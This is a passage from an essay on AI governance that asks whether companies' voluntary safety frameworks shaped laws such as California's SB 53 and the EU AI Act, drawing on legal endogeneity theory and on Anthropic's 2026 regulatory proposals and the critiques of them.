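Abdu and Jacobs do not think turning today's tests into formal standards would solve the problem, because companies have often dominated standards bodies too. From around the 1980s, groups of firms formed their own consortia, which worked faster by consulting fewer people. Abdu and Jacobs would rather have experts on the particular harm and members of the public agree on the goal before anyone designs a test for it. In frontier AI, that would mean deciding how much risk of catastrophe is acceptable, a question companies now answer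 for themselves or leave open.

### When law adopts companies' procedures

Lauren Edelman's theory of legal endogeneity explains how the offices and policies that employers set up in response to a vague law can become part of the law. Personnel managers and lawyers recommend these measures as protection against lawsuits. Once most large employers have them, they look like normal compliance, and judges begin to accept them as evidence of fair treatment, sometimes without asking whether they work.

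American law on sexual harassment illustrates the last step. In two 1998 decisions, the Supreme Court allowed employers to escape liability for some claims by showing that they had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee had unreasonably failed to use the help offered. Complaints procedures that employers had adopted partly to avoid lawsuits thus became part of the legal test.

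Edelman and colleagues studied a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Over that period, judges became more likely to defer to employers' structures, and they deferred most when plaintiffs had little power. Some deference may have been reasonable, since Kalev and colleagues found that employers who made someone responsible for diversity did make progress. But judges could defer to a procedure without learning whether it worked.

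SB 53 fits this theory quite well. Companies invented safety frameworks and system cards, and within about two years of the first framework the Legislature had called them best practice and made them compulsory. Employers' procedures took decades to gain similar standing in the courts. AI companies in California are now regulated, so "escape from regulation" describes the outcome poorly, but the rules largely require what the leading companies were already doing.

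In Edelman's cases, procedures came to substitute for obeying the Civil Rights Act's ban on discrimination. SB 53 bans no particular level of danger, so its procedures cannot substitute for obeying such a ban. Edelman's process might still be completed after an accident, if a company being sued offered its framework as proof of reasonable care and the court accepted it without examining the tests. The EU's rules look more like employment law, because the AI Act imposes a general duty to reduce risk and the code lists procedures that help a company show it has complied.

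A duty to follow a published framework may also lead companies to promise less. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses criticisms from Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode. Calvin says Anthropic was the first company to write a separate "frontier compliance framework" that is weaker than its Responsible Scaling Policy and has no binding provisions on models it uses internally. SB 53 requires a framework to cover internal use, but a company can cover a subject without promising much about it. Amodei defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. If other companies copy it, each could publish an ambitious policy while the Attorney General enforces only a weaker one.

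### The proposals of 2026

In 2026 some companies asked for stricter laws than those in force. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed letting the government block the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. Quartz (2026) reported that the proposal would require independent testing of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, if the developer earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, also wanted President Trump's executive order on AI to go further and require tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

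Mandatory testing can still be weak. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a framework that would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate each frontier model before release. The centre could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline, so an understaffed centre would constrain nobody. The institute also questions the plan to build a new private industry of assessors. It suggests that, with only about five frontier developers, the government might assess models faster and more independently.

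The federal government chose promises instead, and on 29 September the leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. By early December there had been no new laws and no real enforcement since Amodei's September call for a slowdown, according to VandeHei and Allen (2026) in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. This part of the record fits Wagner best, because executives were asking for oversight, people were alarmed, and the government responded with another set of voluntary commitments. But a few months is a short time for Congress, which might have passed nothing even without the accord.

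Anthropic's position on state laws became harder to follow. In its June framework, Anthropic wrote that Congress should not override state law unless it enacted a federal regime at least as strong as the strictest measures in the framework. A draft bill that leaked in the autumn would have overridden much state law. Mowshowitz thought the draft was stronger in some ways and weaker in others than a similar bill, the Frontier Act, and not clearly better than passing nothing. Calvin complained that the draft also set an enormously high bar for the government to block a model. Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the matter better. A federal law of this kind would be an odd way for companies to escape regulation, since they would accept one set of binding rules to get rid of another.

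At the end of November Amodei proposed five elements for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, and a way to pace frontier development overall. In VandeHei and Allen's summary, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training as well as release. Amodei wanted a law because he thought nothing else would bind every company. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published their own call for shared limits on the same day.

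David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to serve its own interests. He wrote that audits and evaluators are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. The concern is reasonable in general but has little force against Anthropic's June proposal, whose thresholds would have exempted any company small enough to find the costs crippling. A law can also favour Anthropic without affecting start-ups, if it requires what Anthropic already does and its large rivals do not.

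In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) raises a different objection, about who should be in charge. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. He asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. Government power to block Anthropic's own training runs would partly answer him, provided that Anthropic did not also write the conditions for using that power.

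Ethics-washing and capture predict different behaviour, although they are easy to combine into one accusation. A company that uses voluntary testing to escape regulation should resist a binding law, while a company seeking capture should ask for one. Critics who make both charges against Anthropic need to specify which law it wants to avoid and which it wants to pass. The details of a bill could then help show whether they are right. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January, so companies may soon have to take positions on bills that could pass.

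### Why the order of events proves little

Voluntary commitments came first and laws followed. The commitments may have given legislators something to copy, or made action seem less urgent, or had no effect on the timing. For any one law, the delay that voluntary testing caused is

delay = date of the law with voluntary testing − date of the law without it

and only the first date is known. California passed SB 53 in September 2025. Perhaps, without any safety frameworks to reassure him, Newsom would have signed SB 1047 a year earlier, in which case the delay was 12 months. Or perhaps legislators with nothing to copy would have taken until September 2027, and the delay was minus 24 months. The known dates are the same in both cases.

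Comparing jurisdictions reveals little about how voluntary commitments affected legislation, because a safety framework generally covers a company's models wherever it sells them. Legislators in California, New York and Brussels could all read the same documents. The commitments and the laws also share a cause, the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which alarmed legislators and put pressure on companies at about the same time.

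What people said and did while writing the laws is better evidence. In November 2023, during the final negotiations over the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of general-purpose models should regulate themselves through codes of conduct. The three governments were openly proposing the kind of substitution Wagner described, with self-regulation taking the place of law. The proposal mostly failed. The Act imposed binding duties on those developers, although the code of practice kept part of the idea.

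Dates also don't measure a law's strength. Voluntary testing could have made SB 53 pass sooner but also weakened it, because legislators who can copy an existing framework have an easy bill to write and less reason to attempt a harder one. The audit requirement that was cut from the bill would be a good place to look for this effect. The committee's analysis attributes the cut to opponents' concerns in general. If the business groups told legislators that companies' own testing made audits unnecessary, and legislators dropped the audits for that reason, then voluntary testing replaced the audit requirement.
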